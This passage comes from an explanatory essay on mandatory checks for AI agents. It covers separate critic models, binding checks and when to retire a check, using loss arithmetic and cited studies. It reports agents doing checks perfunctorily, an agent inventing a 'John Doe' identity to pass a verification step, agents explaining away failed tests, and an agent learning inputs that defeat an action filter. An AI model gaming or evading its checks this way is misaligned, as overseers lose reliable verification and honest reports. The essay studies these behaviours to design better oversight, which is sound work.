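A mandatory check also differs from an emergency stop because the agent should plan for it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim of safe interruptibility as agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. But an agent that doesn't plan for a check may leave no time for it or submit work that isn't ready. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution because the agent should prepare for them. An agent that has learned to act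 as if the check didn't exist also won't run it unprompted, so the developer must keep the gate after training.

### A separate checker

If a second agent does the check, the first no longer has to spend effort on it. The second agent needs its own reason to look, such as a reward for each fault it finds. At a base rate of 2%, it breaks even on checking with a reward of 50 per find, and at 0.5% the reward would have to be 200. The reward must therefore grow as faults become rarer, like the accuracy pay described earlier, unless the developer plants errors. Rewarding finds also requires a penalty for false alarms.

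The table compares the designs at two base rates. The agent bears none of the loss, and the separate checker earns 60 per find. (Total loss leaves out rewards and charges, which only move money or points around.)

| Design | Share checked at 2% | Total loss per item at 2% | Share checked at 0.5% | Total loss per item at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Gate | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
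| Check cost charged either way | Anything | 1.00 to 2.00 | Anything | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Average harm of at most 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| At most 1% of checks skipped | 99% | 1.01 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Separate checker | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |

At a fault rate of 0.5%, the designs that let the check lapse do better, but a separate checker who has stopped looking won't notice if faults become common again.

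The best recent evidence on separate checkers comes from coding. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of building checks into a harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and controls what information the model receives and when it may stop. The comparison used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

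Some harnesses prompted the agent to check its own work when it tried to finish, and others sent the work to a separate, cheaper model. This critic started afresh, could run its own tests, and reported problems for the agent to fix. On Terminal-Bench, the four versions with a critic raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13% to 25% more than running with no added check. Versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and prompted it to keep working raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points and cost 60% to 76% more.

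In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern, tested it and declared the job done. The critic tried a line with the date in a different place, found that the pattern missed it, and sent the work back for the agent to fix, which it did. An agent that tests only the cases it had in mind while writing the code will tend to miss the cases it overlooked.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best self-check did almost as well as the best critic, gaining 6.2 points compared with 6.6, though at a higher cost. The critics received no reward for finding faults, so the experiment supports separating the roles but didn't test how to pay or train the checker. Without any added check, the agents failed 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and a critic that does well at that failure rate may do much worse when only one item in 1,000 is faulty.

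### When a forced check becomes perfunctory

The main objection to mandatory checks is that an agent may do them only superficially. Suppose it can satisfy the requirement with a glance that adds 0.1 to the loss and catches 5% of faults. At a base rate of 2%, the total loss is 0.1 for the glance plus 1.9 for missed faults, the same as with no check. But every item is recorded as checked, so the developer has less reason to suspect a problem than if the agent had skipped checks openly.

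Zhang and colleagues' agents usually responded when the harness reminded them to check. They ran a command within two turns after 90% to 97% of one kind of reminder. But the command didn't always test what mattered. One agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked that it had swapped in words the task didn't allow. Another confirmed that a database query gave the right output but not that it ran fast enough. Both faults got through, though these agents may have misunderstood the task rather than tried to save effort.

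In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models on simulated customer service. In one task, a customer didn't want to give identifying details and asked for another way to verify. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, the system accepted the invented identity, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. The agent had completed the identity check, but the lookup could not have shown who the customer was.

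A developer can make a check harder to bypass by making the action depend on the check's result, not just on whether the agent ran it. Software outside the agent tests the exact version that will be released and allows the action only if that version passes. Any later change cancels the pass. The agent should not write the test, because it could write one that is easy to pass.

Binding also stops the agent from explaining a bad result away, as coding agents did with most of their failed tests in Wang and colleagues' study. If an agent acts on only a share r of the faults a perfect check finds, then

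value of the check = rpL − c

At a base rate of 2%, this is 2r − 1, so the check loses money if the agent ignores more than half of its findings.

In Althoubi's tests on code edits, binding nearly eliminated silent errors but led to many refused edits. Some agents specify an edit by line number, and when the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of such edits silently changed the wrong lines. A gate that applied an edit only if it could match the surrounding text with confidence made one silent error in 8,320 trials. On single edits to files that had changed, the gate applied 51% correctly, compared with 98% for a looser method, and refused most of the rest. A refusal usually does less harm than a corrupted file because the agent can try again.

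Having an agent revise a rejected action doesn't always work. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, a verifier reviewed each action and sent rejected ones back for revision. It intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The added planning and verification multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

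This result is weaker evidence about the drawbacks of enforcement than it seems. Without the verifier, the same agents completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks correctly and safely, so enforcement didn't disrupt work that was going well. Both models were also far less capable than current agents. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this one study, and they give most of the field's main claims their lowest grade for certainty.

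The verifier in that experiment was not fully binding, since the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections. This made little difference, because it happened in only 28 conversations, under 1.5% of those with a verifier, and only one of the 28 ended in success. However, an agent that kept learning could discover that repeating a proposal three times gets it accepted.

Sah and colleagues found that invented identifiers were the most common violation. They propose a gate that rejects any identifier that didn't appear in an earlier result from the system. This gate would stop an agent from using an invented account number, but a search for "John Doe" would need another rule requiring that the name come from the customer.

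Making a check binding gives a learning agent more to gain from fooling it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions. Exact tests are harder to fool, but they cover only what a developer can define exactly. For everything else, the developer still has to measure how often the check catches errors, either by planting errors or by checking a random sample a second time.

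### Retiring a mandatory check

A check that no one may drop can stay in place after it has become worse than no check. At a base rate of 0.5%, the gate in the table loses 0.5 more per item than having no check. Whoever bears the loss or answers for it should decide when to end the check, not the agent that pays for it, since that agent saves 1 on every dropped check and bears none of the harm. For example, the FDA decided when to end Zika screening of donated blood, rather than the blood centers that were paying for it.

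An agent's own record of clean results is also poor evidence that a check can be dropped, because perfunctory checks miss faults and so produce clean results too. If a check catches 5% of faults, 300 clean results show only that the base rate is below 20%. Someone other than the agent should measure the detection rate before anyone relies on the record.

Even with a perfect check, a developer who waits for a long clean run will eventually see one by chance, as under Dodge's plan. A test that stays valid however often the developer looks avoids this mistake. One version starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each check by

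- 0.999/0.99 if the item is sound
- 0.001/0.01 if the item is faulty

These factors compare how likely the result is at a base rate of 0.1% with how likely it is at 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A developer who retires the check when the score reaches 20 needs 332 clean results, plus about 254 more for each fault found. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of ever retiring the check by mistake is about 0.1%.

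*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses tests of this kind to decide when a language model's answers are reliable enough to act on. It finds that checking a random share of cases keeps the evidence valid but makes it accumulate more slowly, by a factor of at most one divided by that share. A developer who checks a random tenth of cases may therefore wait up to ten times as long as one who checks every case.

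Zhang and colleagues advise against asking agents to recheck their own work at the end, because the gains were small for the extra work. This advice is reasonable for ordinary coding tasks, but their benchmarks, like the mathematics tests described earlier, can't show whether a check against a rare disaster is worth keeping.

A clean record also can't show what will happen once the check ends. The developer should therefore reduce the check to a sampling floor before removing it. A 1% floor costs only 0.01 per item in the running case. If the check was deterring violations, the floor has to be high enough to keep deterring them.
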